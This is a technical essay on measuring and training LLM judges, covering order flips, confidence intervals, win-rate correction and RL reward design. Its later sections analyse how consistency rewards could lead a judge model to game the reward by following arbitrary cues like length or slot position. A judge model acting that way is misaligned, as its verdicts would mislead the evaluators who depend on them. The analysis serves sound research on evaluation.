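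Verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped aren't always accurate enough to accept. Shaik and colleagues' small models were right on only 60–69% of them, so an evaluator with a threshold of 75% would have to reject these as well as the verdicts that flip. Rejecting only the verdicts that flip gives each judge one fixed coverage, so the evaluator can't choose to accept fewer verdicts in order to reduce errors.

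*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses three warning signs for a panel of judges: sensitivity to changes such as a swap, an even split in the panel's estimated preference, and a mismatch between each judge's confidence and what the rest of the panel would predict. On Chatbot Arena pairs, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time overall and 19.5% of the time on the half with the lowest combined risk. The error rate was 22% on the half that the best of four simpler measures rated safest. Ba and colleagues also caution that judges can agree because they share a bias, in which case neither disagreement nor flips will reveal the error.

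If an evaluator turns flips into abstentions, the comparison has to account for coverage. Dropping flips made judge B slightly more accurate than judge A, but for every 100 pairs, A gets 64 right and 4 wrong, while B gets about 42 right and 2 wrong. B scores higher only if the penalty for an error is more than about ten times the credit for a correct verdict.

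## Comparing judges and reporting the result

Judges A and B are invented, so their accuracies are exact. An evaluator scores a real judge on a sample of pairs, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies between samples. For a judge with one right or wrong verdict per pair, it is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N the number of pairs. For 60% accuracy on 92 pairs, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/92) = 0.051, or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, which here is from 50% to 70%.

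### Counting pairs instead of verdicts

Running 500 pairs in both orders produces 1,000 verdicts, but the two verdicts on a pair are not independent. Under order-averaged accuracy, each pair earns 0, ½ or 1. If a is the order-averaged accuracy, the variance of a pair's score is a(1 − a) minus a quarter of the flip rate, and the standard error is the square root of that variance divided by N. Here is what this gives for a judge with 80% accuracy on 500 pairs:

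| Flip rate | Standard error, counting 500 pairs | Standard error, counting 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 32% | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 40% | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |

The two methods agree only at a flip rate of 32%, the rate we would expect if errors in the two orders were unrelated. A judge that seldom flips makes the same mistakes in both orders, so the second order adds little information and an interval based on the verdict count is too narrow. At a flip rate of 40%, every error is part of a flip, and that interval is too wide.

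Pairs that share a prompt are not independent either. If each prompt has m pairs and scores within a prompt have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The study that measured intra-pair instability had 650 questions with 15 pairs each. With a correlation of only 0.1, its 9,750 pairs would be equivalent to about 4,060 independent ones.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, handles both problems without a formula:

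1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each prompt drawn, take all its pairs and both orders of each pair.
3. Calculate the score.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

If no two pairs share a prompt, this amounts to resampling pairs.

The interval describes how much the judge's score would vary across new sets of pairs of the same kind. The score normally varies less when the judge is rerun on the same pairs. A judge that always repeats its verdicts would get the same score on every rerun, but with 92 pairs its standard error would still be about 5 points.

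### Testing two judges on the same pairs

Some pairs are hard for every judge, so when two judges are tested on the same pairs, an unusually easy or hard set tends to raise or lower both scores. A paired test removes this shared effect by looking only at the pairs where the judges' scores differ. For right-or-wrong scores, the usual paired test is McNemar's test, which counts the pairs that only the first judge got right and the pairs that only the second did. If the judges are equally accurate, the two counts should be about equal.

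Two judges' accuracies alone aren't enough to test whether the difference between them could be chance. Suppose judge X is right on 55 of 92 pairs and judge Y on 46. With those same accuracies, X alone could be right on 21 pairs and Y alone on 12, or X alone on 11 and Y alone on 2. Two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least as uneven as the first about 16% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second about 2% of the time.

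When flips or ties earn half credit, the evaluator can subtract one judge's score from the other's on each pair. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √N. If pairs share prompts, bootstrapping the differences by prompt is safer.

The number of pairs needed to tell a 60% judge from a 65% judge depends on D, the share of pairs on which exactly one of them is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly 2.8² × (D − 0.05²)/0.05²:

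| Pairs on which exactly one judge is right | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 47% (unrelated errors) | about 1,470 |
| 20% | about 620 |
| 10% | about 310 |

By the same calculation, the smallest difference that 92 pairs can reliably detect is 13 points if D is 20%, and 19 points if the errors are unrelated.

### TASTE and its 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each gold label comes from one researcher who reported strong confidence about both proposals and scored them at least 2 points apart, so the benchmark leaves out most close calls.

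A model gives the probability that the first proposal got the higher score. It does this for both orders of the proposals, with the research questions visible and then hidden, which produces four probabilities. The appendix specifies that Baig and colleagues average these and count the proposal above 0.5 as the model's choice, with half credit for exactly 0.5. The main text instead describes averaging performance, which would give a different score to a judge whose choice changes across the four cases.

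The 19 models, released between October 2025 and July 2026, scored from 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60% (Fable 5). A judge that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% on 95% of such tests. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored narrowly above that range and every other model scored within it.

Fable 5's result is less impressive because it was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently at random, the best would have got at least 55 of the 92 pairs right about half the time. Other evidence suggests that Fable 5 has some ability. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved in both formats. However, both increases were measured on the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent evidence.

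Those pairs also overlap, because they contain only 50 proposals and four of these appear in ten pairs each. If a judge misjudges one of the four, it may get most of those ten pairs wrong. A correlation of 0.3 within each group of ten would raise the standard error for a guessing judge from 5.2 points to 7.7, which would put Fable 5's result well within the range expected from guessing. Resampling prompts doesn't fully solve this, because 74 of the pairs combine proposals from two different prompts. An evaluator could instead resample proposals and weight each pair by multiplying the number of times each of its two proposals was drawn, though this tends to make the interval too wide.

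Haiku 4.5's score depends heavily on the four proposals. It scored 56% overall but 40% on the 52 pairs that don't include them, so it must have been right on about 76% of the other 40 pairs.

### When a score is below chance

On 92 independent pairs, a judge is significantly worse than guessing, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, if it gets 36 or fewer right (39%). Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% is just above that threshold. On the 52 pairs without the four common proposals, however, it scored 27%, which is 3.3 standard errors below 50%. If 19 judges were all guessing, the chance that at least one would score that far from 50% in either direction is less than 3%. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because some of the 52 pairs still share proposals, and the subset is only one of several ways to divide the results.

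A judge that really is below chance can tell the responses apart but prefers the wrong ones. Baig and colleagues found one likely reason in the 18 of the 92 pairs where both proposals answered the same research question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often based their choice on it anyway. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 22% to 56%. With only 18 pairs, the figures for single models are very rough, but 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% with the question visible.

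### How much the order mattered

Swapping the proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 points, which is the average change for the most affected model, Qwen3.7-Max. The appendix on consistency compares this with the change when a model answers again in the same order:

| Model | Average change after a swap | Average change in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4 points | 4 points |
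| Opus 5 | 7 points | 5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 points | 9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 points | 19 points |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 points | 16 points |

Fable 5's changes can therefore be explained without an order effect. For Qwen3.7-Max, order alone accounts for about √(25² − 16²), or 19 points, if both kinds of change are roughly normal. Subtracting 16 from 25 would understate the effect of order, because independent sources of variation combine by adding their squares.

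Models that changed more after a swap also tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.46. With 19 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.76 to −0.01, so the relationship could be very weak. These figures also don't measure how many verdicts flipped, because a 4-point change can reverse a choice at 0.51 but a 25-point change can't reverse one at 0.90.

### Whether the human score follows the same rule

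Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. They compared each gold label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. On seven pairs, those researchers never scored one proposal above the other, so the 77% covers only the other 85 pairs, while the models had to answer all 92.

Baig and colleagues also report how the held-out researchers voted on each pair, and how often Fable 5 was right in each group. The last column converts its percentages into pairs:

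| Held-out researchers | Pairs | Fable 5 right |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly agreed with the gold label | 63 | about 40.5 |
| Mostly disagreed | 16 | 9 |
| Split evenly | 6 | 3 |
| No preference | 7 | 3 |

The models get half credit for a probability of 0.5. If the researchers likewise get half credit for the last two groups, they score 69.5 out of 92, or 75.5%. The treatment of ties therefore explains less than 2 points of the gap.

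The same counts allow a paired comparison. The researchers had a majority view on 79 pairs. Only they were right on 22 or 23 of these, and only Fable 5 was right on 9. Equally accurate judges would produce a split at least this uneven only 2–3% of the time. Over all 92 pairs, the researchers lead Fable 5 by 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 27.

This calculation treats the pairs as independent, and the result depends heavily on the four common proposals. Without them, the human score falls to about 70% and Fable 5's rises to 62%. An 8-point lead on 52 pairs could easily be due to chance, so the researchers are probably, but not certainly, better than Fable 5 at this task.

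The two scores also come from different procedures. The researchers scored three proposals at a time, each from 1 to 5, and for most pairs the two proposals' scores may come from different people. Baig and colleagues think this slightly understates human agreement, because people use the scale differently. Fable 5 did nearly as well, at 58%, when it scored each proposal separately, so having to compare two proposals directly probably isn't what holds it back. Unlike the models, the researchers also had a discussion before settling on their scores. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and questioned whether they or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

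Refusals also affected 9 of Fable 5's 184 combinations of pair and question setting. Baig and colleagues filled the gaps first with Fable 5's answer in the other order, then with its answer at lower effort, and as a last resort with Opus 4.8's answer. A few of the verdicts credited to Fable 5 may therefore partly reflect another model.

### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

Evaluators often use a judge to estimate a win rate, the share of prompts on which people would prefer one model's response to another's. Suppose the true win rate is 70% and the judge is right on 80% of pairs, whichever model wrote the better response. The estimated win rate will be about 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Judging more pairs narrows the confidence interval around 62% but doesn't remove the 8-point error.

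Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It needs two rates, both measured against human labels. The hit rate, h, is the share of the model's true wins that the judge also calls wins. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of its true losses that the judge calls wins. These rates depend on which model wrote the response, whereas H and F in signal detection theory depend on the slot. If θ is the true win rate:

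- Reported win rate = θh + (1 − θ)f
- Corrected win rate = (reported win rate − f)/(h − f)

Suppose a judge has an h of 0.9 and an f of 0.3, perhaps because it favors the model's long responses. If the model truly wins 40% of the time, the judge reports 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%, so a losing model appears to be winning. The correction gives (0.54 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 40%. This judge overstates true win rates below 75% and understates those above 75%.

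An evaluator has to estimate h and f from pairs with human labels. Suppose the 54% comes from 1,000 pairs, and the two rates come from 100 true wins and 100 true losses. The ordinary 95% interval around the raw figure runs from 51% to 57% and excludes the true value. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which includes the uncertainty in h and f, runs from about 28% to 51%. It is much wider mainly because the 200 human labels leave both rates uncertain, and dividing by h − f magnifies every error.

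Someone with 200 human labels could also estimate the win rate from those labels alone, without a judge. If the labels came from a random sample of pairs, the standard error would be 3.5 points, compared with 5.6 for the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than the labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate on true wins and true losses, that accuracy has to exceed about 85%, and the true win rate can't be too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

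The correction is more attractive when the human labels will be reused for later tests. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the true win rate changes, provided that h and f don't. A common alternative subtracts the judge's average error on the labeled pairs. In the example, half of the labeled pairs are true wins but the judge gives a win rate of 60%, so this method subtracts 10 points from 54% and gets 44% instead of 40%.

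A pairwise judge's h and f can easily change from one model to the next. A new model may write longer responses, or differ from its opponent by a larger margin, and either could change how often the judge is right. If h rose to 0.95 and f to 0.35 without the evaluator noticing, the judge would report 59% and the correction would give 48%. Labeling some pairs from each new model is a sensible way to check for such changes. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses.

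Correcting each win rate can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six Chatbot Arena models 100 times, each time using a random 10% of the human-labeled pairs to estimate the judge's error rates:

| Judge | Raw ranking fully correct | Corrected ranking fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of pairs for calibration | 61% | 75% |

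GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the models well, so a correction based on few labels mostly added noise.

The formula also assumes that every pair has a human winner. With ties, the evaluator must estimate how often the judge reports a win, a tie or a loss for each of the three human labels. That takes six rates instead of two, and enough pairs with each human label to estimate them. When Lee and colleagues simulated a version with six categories, the correction removed most of the bias but made the standard errors about two to five times as large.

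### What to publish

A table of outcomes for each pair lets readers apply whichever scoring rule they need. This one describes an invented judge on 500 pairs. The rows give its verdict when the better response is first, and the columns its verdict when the better response is second:

| | Right | Tie | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 290 | 20 | 70 | 5 |
| **Tie** | 15 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
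| **Wrong** | 20 | 5 | 35 | 0 |
| **No verdict** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The judge's both-orders accuracy is 58%, and JudgeBench's more lenient treatment of single ties raises that to 65%. Order averaging gives 76% if a tie earns half credit and a missing verdict earns nothing. Counting only the pairs on which the judge picked the same response twice gives 89%. The table also shows that the judge favors the first slot, which it picked both times in 70 of the 90 flips.

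A minimum report would contain:

1. **The outcome table**, with the number of pairs, the number of separate prompts and the source of the gold labels.
2. **H and F**, which for this judge are 77% and 23% of all showings, and the tie rate in each order.
3. **Abstentions, refusals and unreadable outputs**, counted separately in each order.
4. **Repeats**, including how many there were, the settings, and how often the judge disagreed with itself in the same order.
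5. **The scoring rule**, with the credit for a flip, a tie and a missing verdict, and the scores that a coin-tossing judge and one that always picks the first slot would get.
6. **A 95% interval** from resampling whole pairs or prompts. For two judges, this should be an interval for the difference, with the number of pairs that only one of them got right.
7. **Any correction to a win rate**, alongside the raw figure, h, f and the number of human labels behind each.

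## When the scoring rule becomes the reward for training a judge

When a developer trains a judge using a scoring rule as the reward, any behavior the rule scores too highly becomes more common. Using the same rule only for evaluation leaves the judge unchanged.

Developers increasingly train judges by reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues contrast this with older methods that train on explanations written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning needs only pairs and gold labels. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant version, which has four steps:

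1. The judge reads a pair and writes several outputs, each an explanation that ends in a verdict.
2. Software gives each output a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the gold label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. An update makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

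The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses it with exactly this reward to train a judge that predicts which of two research ideas will have more impact. If six of eight verdicts on a pair are right, each right verdict gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

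### What each reward pays when the judge sees no difference

Suppose one response is better but, given everything the judge has detected about the two, the gold label is equally likely to favor either. Suppose also that the reward is 1 if the judge is right in both orders and 0 otherwise. The judge then earns the reward only if it picks the same response both times and that response happens to be the better one. If its pick flips between orders with probability F, its expected reward is (1 − F)/2.

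On these pairs, then, the both-orders reward only encourages the judge to pick the same response in both orders. Its average reward is the chance score from the earlier comparison of rules: 0.25 if it guesses afresh each time, 0 if it always picks the same slot, and 0.5 if it follows any stable feature of the content, such as length. Rewarding each verdict separately would give an average of 0.5 in all three cases.

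The next table adds ties, abstentions and a penalty of 3 for errors. Figures in the two "each verdict" columns are averages per verdict, and the others are per pair.

| When it sees no difference, the judge | Each verdict: right 1, wrong 0 | Each verdict: right 1, wrong −3 | Right twice 1, otherwise 0 | Right twice 1, wrong twice −3, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
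| Always picks the first slot | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows a stable cue in the content | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Ties or abstains, for no credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ties or abstains, for half credit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the both-orders reward, half credit gives a tie the same expected reward as following an arbitrary cue, so a developer who wants the judge to declare a tie when it is unsure has to set the credit slightly above half. The reward in the last column penalizes stable errors but not flips. A judge without a tie option can avoid the penalty by picking the first slot whenever it is unsure, so training on this reward would teach it to use position preference as a substitute for abstaining.

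The both-orders reward can even favor a cue that is wrong more often than right. If a cue picks the better response on a share q of these pairs, a judge that switches from guessing to the cue gains q − 0.5 when each verdict is rewarded separately, and q − 0.25 under the both-orders reward. In Nandakishore's test, choosing the longer response was right on 46.7% of JudgeBench pairs. A judge that chose the longer response instead of guessing would lose about 3 points with separate rewards and gain about 22 with the both-orders reward.

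A slight lean is enough to start the process. If the judge picks response X 55% of the time in one order, it gets more reward by also leaning towards X in the other order, and each lean then increases the reward for the other. The reward doesn't determine which feature the judge comes to rely on, but length and formatting are plausible candidates because they are easy to detect in almost any pair.

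The same pressure can also improve a judge. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on a particular pair, and its errors in the two orders are independent. It earns 0.49 on average under the both-orders reward, slightly less than it would by following an irrelevant cue. If it always gave the verdict it already favors, it would be right every time and earn 1. The reward therefore encourages a judge both to use real evidence more reliably and to break ties arbitrarily, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

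### J1 and its consistency reward

Whitehouse and colleagues tested such a reward on J1, their family of judges trained with GRPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses, 17,000 to real user prompts and 5,000 to mathematics problems. To produce the worse response to each user prompt, a language model altered the prompt and answered the altered version. For each mathematics problem, the worse response reached a wrong answer. Both orders of a pair went into the same training batch, and the judge generated five outputs for each order.

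The main J1 judges earned 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. One 8B version instead earned 1 only if it was right in both orders. The table shows how it compares with the other 8B judges, with accuracy averaged over the two orders:

| 8B pairwise judge | PPE: averaged | PPE: both orders | PPE: flips | JudgeBench: averaged | JudgeBench: both orders | JudgeBench: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
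| Before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 54.9% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 53.9% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Trained on both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 57.3% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Both orders, with consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.5% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

On PPE Correctness, both-orders accuracy rose by 4.8 points, but accuracy fell slightly in each single order, from 59.2% to 58.4% in one and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other. Calculated from these scores, the share of pairs the judge got right in exactly one order fell by 10.6 points, from 39.4% to 28.8%. The share it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share it got wrong in both rose by 5.8. The published flip rates give a smaller rise in the share wrong in both orders, 3.3 points. The judge became more consistent, but where it stopped contradicting itself,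 it chose the better response no more often than chance.

The consistency reward did better on JudgeBench, where averaged accuracy rose by 1.2 points. The share of pairs that the judge got right both times rose by 3.4 points, while the share it got wrong both times rose by 1 point. But JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so a 1.2-point rise amounts to about four pairs. The PPE Correctness result deserves more weight because that benchmark has 12,700 pairs.

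In another experiment, Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Both-orders accuracy rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench but fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that test instruction-following. In standard GRPO, the negative reward should make almost no difference, because if every output is either right or wrong, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages whether an error earns 0 or −1. Much of the change in accuracy was therefore probably chance variation between training runs, and the 3.4-point gain from the consistency reward on JudgeBench could be too.

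The other variations made little difference or lowered accuracy. Rewarding correct formatting brought no noticeable improvement, and a prompt that told the judge to plan its evaluation first did about as well as the simpler default. Asking the judge for scores, with or without a verdict, also produced similar results. Removing the penalty for drifting away from the original model left the JudgeBench score almost unchanged, at 42.9%, but lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 69.8% on RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style sway the judge.

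### Scoring J1's pairwise and pointwise judges alike

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pointwise judges, which score each response alone, and paid them 1 for giving the better response the higher score. At 8B, half credit for equal scores and flips removed the pointwise judge's lead on PPE Correctness, as the earlier comparison of scoring rules showed. The last two columns below, a new calculation from the published figures, extend that comparison to JudgeBench and the 70B judges:

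| | Pointwise, no credit | Pairwise, no credit | Pointwise, half credit | Pairwise, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE Correctness | 53.8% | 39.1% | 58.5% | 58.8% |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 57.7% | 42.0% | 61.7% | 57.3% |
| 70B, PPE Correctness | 65.0% | 61.2% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.8% |

Half credit removes the pointwise judges' lead on PPE Correctness at both sizes, leaving them nearly equal to the pairwise judges. On JudgeBench, the 8B pointwise judge's lead shrinks from about 16 points to 4. The 70B judges were level there without credit, and half credit puts the pairwise judge ahead.

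Half credit may undervalue the pointwise judges, because a judge that gives two responses the same score may still be able to tell which is better. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores per response, which breaks most ties, the 70B pointwise judge reached 74.8% on PPE Correctness. The 70B pairwise judge reached 73.7% with a majority vote over 32 verdicts. At 8B, the pairwise judge was ahead, 61.9% to 60.7%. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* also found that a judge could often pick the better of two responses it had scored equally when it compared them directly. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% where the true difference was small to 94.1% where it was large.

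### Other ways to train for consistency

A developer can link training across the two orders without directly rewarding consistency. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, sample 16 outputs in each order and reward each verdict separately. They then compute two advantages for every output, one relative to the 16 outputs in its own order and one relative to all 32, and add them.

This matters most when the judge always picks the same slot. Its verdicts are then all right in one order and all wrong in the other, so rewards don't vary within either group and ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal. The shared comparison gives the right verdicts a positive advantage and the wrong ones a negative one. Unlike J1's consistency reward, it doesn't reward following an arbitrary cue more than guessing, because each verdict is still rewarded separately.

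Xu and colleagues started from CompassJudger 7B, an existing judge, and compared several kinds of training on JudgeBench. The last column is again a new calculation, which assumes that every output contained a definite choice:

| Training | Right in both orders | Same choice in both orders | With half credit for flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
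| Ordinary GRPO, both orders, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 62.9% |
| Linked orders | 56.9% | 81.1% | 66.3% |

Linking the orders raised the strict score by 7.7 points, but the gain is only 1.6 points when flips earn half credit. That is still better than J1's result on PPE Correctness. Flips fell by 12.3 points, of which 7.7 became right in both orders and 4.6 became wrong in both, so the judge settled on the better response more often than not. Ordinary training on both orders raised the strict score by 2.6 points but lowered the half-credit score by 1.8, a drop that the strict score alone would not show.

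Other developers reward agreement between the two orders directly. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give each verdict 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, then add λ if the judge picks the same response in both orders and subtract λ if it doesn't. A judge that changes its pick is right once and wrong once, so it averages −λ per verdict, while a judge that is wrong both times averages −1 + λ. If λ is above 0.5, the judge therefore scores higher by being wrong twice than by being right once. When the judge sees no difference between the responses, it averages λ by choosing on a cue that doesn't depend on their order, 0 by guessing at random, and −λ by always picking the same position. They report much less bias towards positions and labels, with overall performance remaining high.

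Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, go further and train a judge without gold labels. For each pair, they add the average of the judge's eight current verdicts to the average of the labels it produced for that pair earlier in training. The sign of the sum becomes the new label. A verdict earns 1 for matching this label and −1 for contradicting it, and explanations that resemble the judge's other explanations can earn a small bonus. If all the earlier labels favored one response, eight unanimous verdicts for the other can only cancel them out. This reward reinforces any stable habit, including always choosing the response in the same position.

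In practice, training raised Qwen3 8B's average score on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning on gold labels. Both-orders accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 54.3% to 56.9%. Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself can evidently make its verdicts more accurate, probably because its most frequent verdict on a pair is right more often than a single verdict.

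### Training with ties and abstentions

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* notes that a judge's verdicts can include "tie" or "unknown", but trains its own judge to choose between two responses. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes ties. In its reinforcement learning stage, a pairwise verdict earns 2 points if it matches the gold scores and 0 otherwise. A tie matches only if the two gold scores are equal.

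Under this reward, the best use of ties depends on the training data. Let g be the share of gold ties among pairs where the judge detects no difference. On these pairs, calling a tie is right with probability g and picking a response is right with probability (1 − g)/2, so a tie earns more reward only if g is above one third. Ties made up 3.9% of the 7,900 comparisons sampled for FairJudge's training data. If the judge detected no difference on 10% of pairs, including every gold tie, g would be 39% and it should call a tie. If that 10% were 20% instead, g would be about 20% and it should guess.

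Reinforcement learning was the last of three training stages, which together raised the 8B model's agreement with human labels on one test set from 69.6% to 76.8%. Its F1 score rose much more, from 54.1% to 72.2%. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it gives equal weight to ties and to wins for each response, so the larger rise suggests that the judge improved most on a kind of verdict it had handled badly, quite possibly ties. Without reinforcement learning, agreement reached only 74.5%, so most of the gain came from the earlier stages.

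Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can cancel out the size of the credit for abstaining. If some outputs abstain and all the others are wrong, the abstentions get the same advantage whether they earn 0.1 or 0.9. If the others are all correct, abstaining looks equally bad at either credit. With groups of only two outputs, abstaining would therefore be favored only when the judge is right less than half the time, which a pairwise judge can always avoid. With a credit of 0.75, the judge might then learn nothing about when to abstain.

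*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports this problem from using a judge to train models that answer factual questions. The paper's response was to stop dividing by the standard deviation and to give "I don't know" a credit of 0.85. It concludes that, for judges of the size tested that work without a reference answer, making the judge stricter about which answers it accepts is a better way to teach abstention. We found no study that trains a pairwise judge with a reward for abstaining, so we don't know whether either method would work for pairwise judges.

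### Does consistency training teach shortcuts?

Given the payoffs, we expect a both-orders reward to make a judge rely more on superficial cues when it is unsure. We found no test of this prediction. Whitehouse and colleagues measured several versions of J1 on RM-Bench, the style test, but not the version trained with the consistency reward. Their PPE result shows that the judge broke ties no better than chance, but not what it used to break them.

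Two results offer indirect evidence against a large effect. Liang and colleagues' training raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on RM-Bench from 75.8% to 78.3%, almost the same as training on gold labels (78.2%), so the judge didn't become more vulnerable to style overall. However, their reward was for agreement between repeated verdicts, not between orders. Xu and colleagues also tested their judge on ReasoningJudgeBench, for which they had chosen pairs that differed as little as possible in length. Consistency rose by about 12 points both there and on JudgeBench, where they had not matched lengths. If length had been the main tie-breaker, we would expect a smaller rise on the matched pairs. The judge could still have used another cue, and Xu and colleagues' reward doesn't favor cues as strongly as J1's.

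Other evidence shows that a consistent judge can still be swayed by such cues. Reward models score each response separately, so they normally can't flip their verdict when the two responses are swapped. Yet *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that their accuracy on mathematics problems depended on length. One model built on Llama 8B preferred the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was the concise one and 56.2% when it was the verbose one. A smaller model, DeBERTa, showed the opposite pattern, preferring the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose.

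*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested 15 judges with cues such as padding, fake citations and an emotional tone. Eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. These were more repeatable than the 2026 language models but also more biased. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone cut a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Most kinds of cue mainly changed verdicts that the model had been unsure of, and those are the pairs on which a judge can earn more from a both-orders reward by using a tie-breaker.

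Their method could also test the prediction directly. A developer would train two copies of a judge on the same pairs, one rewarded on each verdict and the other only when it is right in both orders, then pad one response in each of a set of close pairs. The bias is the share of verdicts that change after padding, minus the share that change when the judge sees the original pair again. The developer should pad the better response in some trials and the worse one in others, as Lukassen and colleagues did, because a judge may favor longer responses or shorter ones. If the payoff analysis is right, padding will change more of the second copy's verdicts.

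The incentive may be weaker for the newest models. Lukassen and colleagues found that language models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when the order of the responses was swapped. But even the most consistent of Han and Kim's recent judges contradicted itself on about a tenth of pairs, so some incentive remains where the responses are close.

### Is consistency worth having anyway?

A developer can reasonably argue that consistency is valuable even if accuracy doesn't improve. The order of two responses has nothing to do with their quality, and nobody can manipulate a consistent judge by choosing the order. An evaluator also needs to run such a judge only once per pair, which halves the computation. On PPE Correctness, J1's consistency reward reduced flips by about 8 points and lowered averaged accuracy by half a point, a tradeoff many users would accept.

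The drawback is that flips become a less useful warning of errors. Before the consistency reward, J1 picked the same response in both orders on about 61% of PPE pairs and was right on 64.5% of those. Afterwards, it did so on 71% and was right on 61.7%. An evaluator could have done at least as well by keeping the original judge and settling about a quarter of its flips with a coin toss. That would have made it right in both orders on 44.4% of all pairs, compared with 43.9% for the judge trained for consistency. Unlike a coin toss, a cue learned for consistency might systematically favor long responses, and a reward model trained on the verdicts could then pick up that bias.

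Some stable tie-breakers are substantive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that asking judges to write their own criteria before comparing responses reduced inconsistency within pairs by 16.1%. Such criteria can settle close pairs for reasons a person could inspect and dispute.

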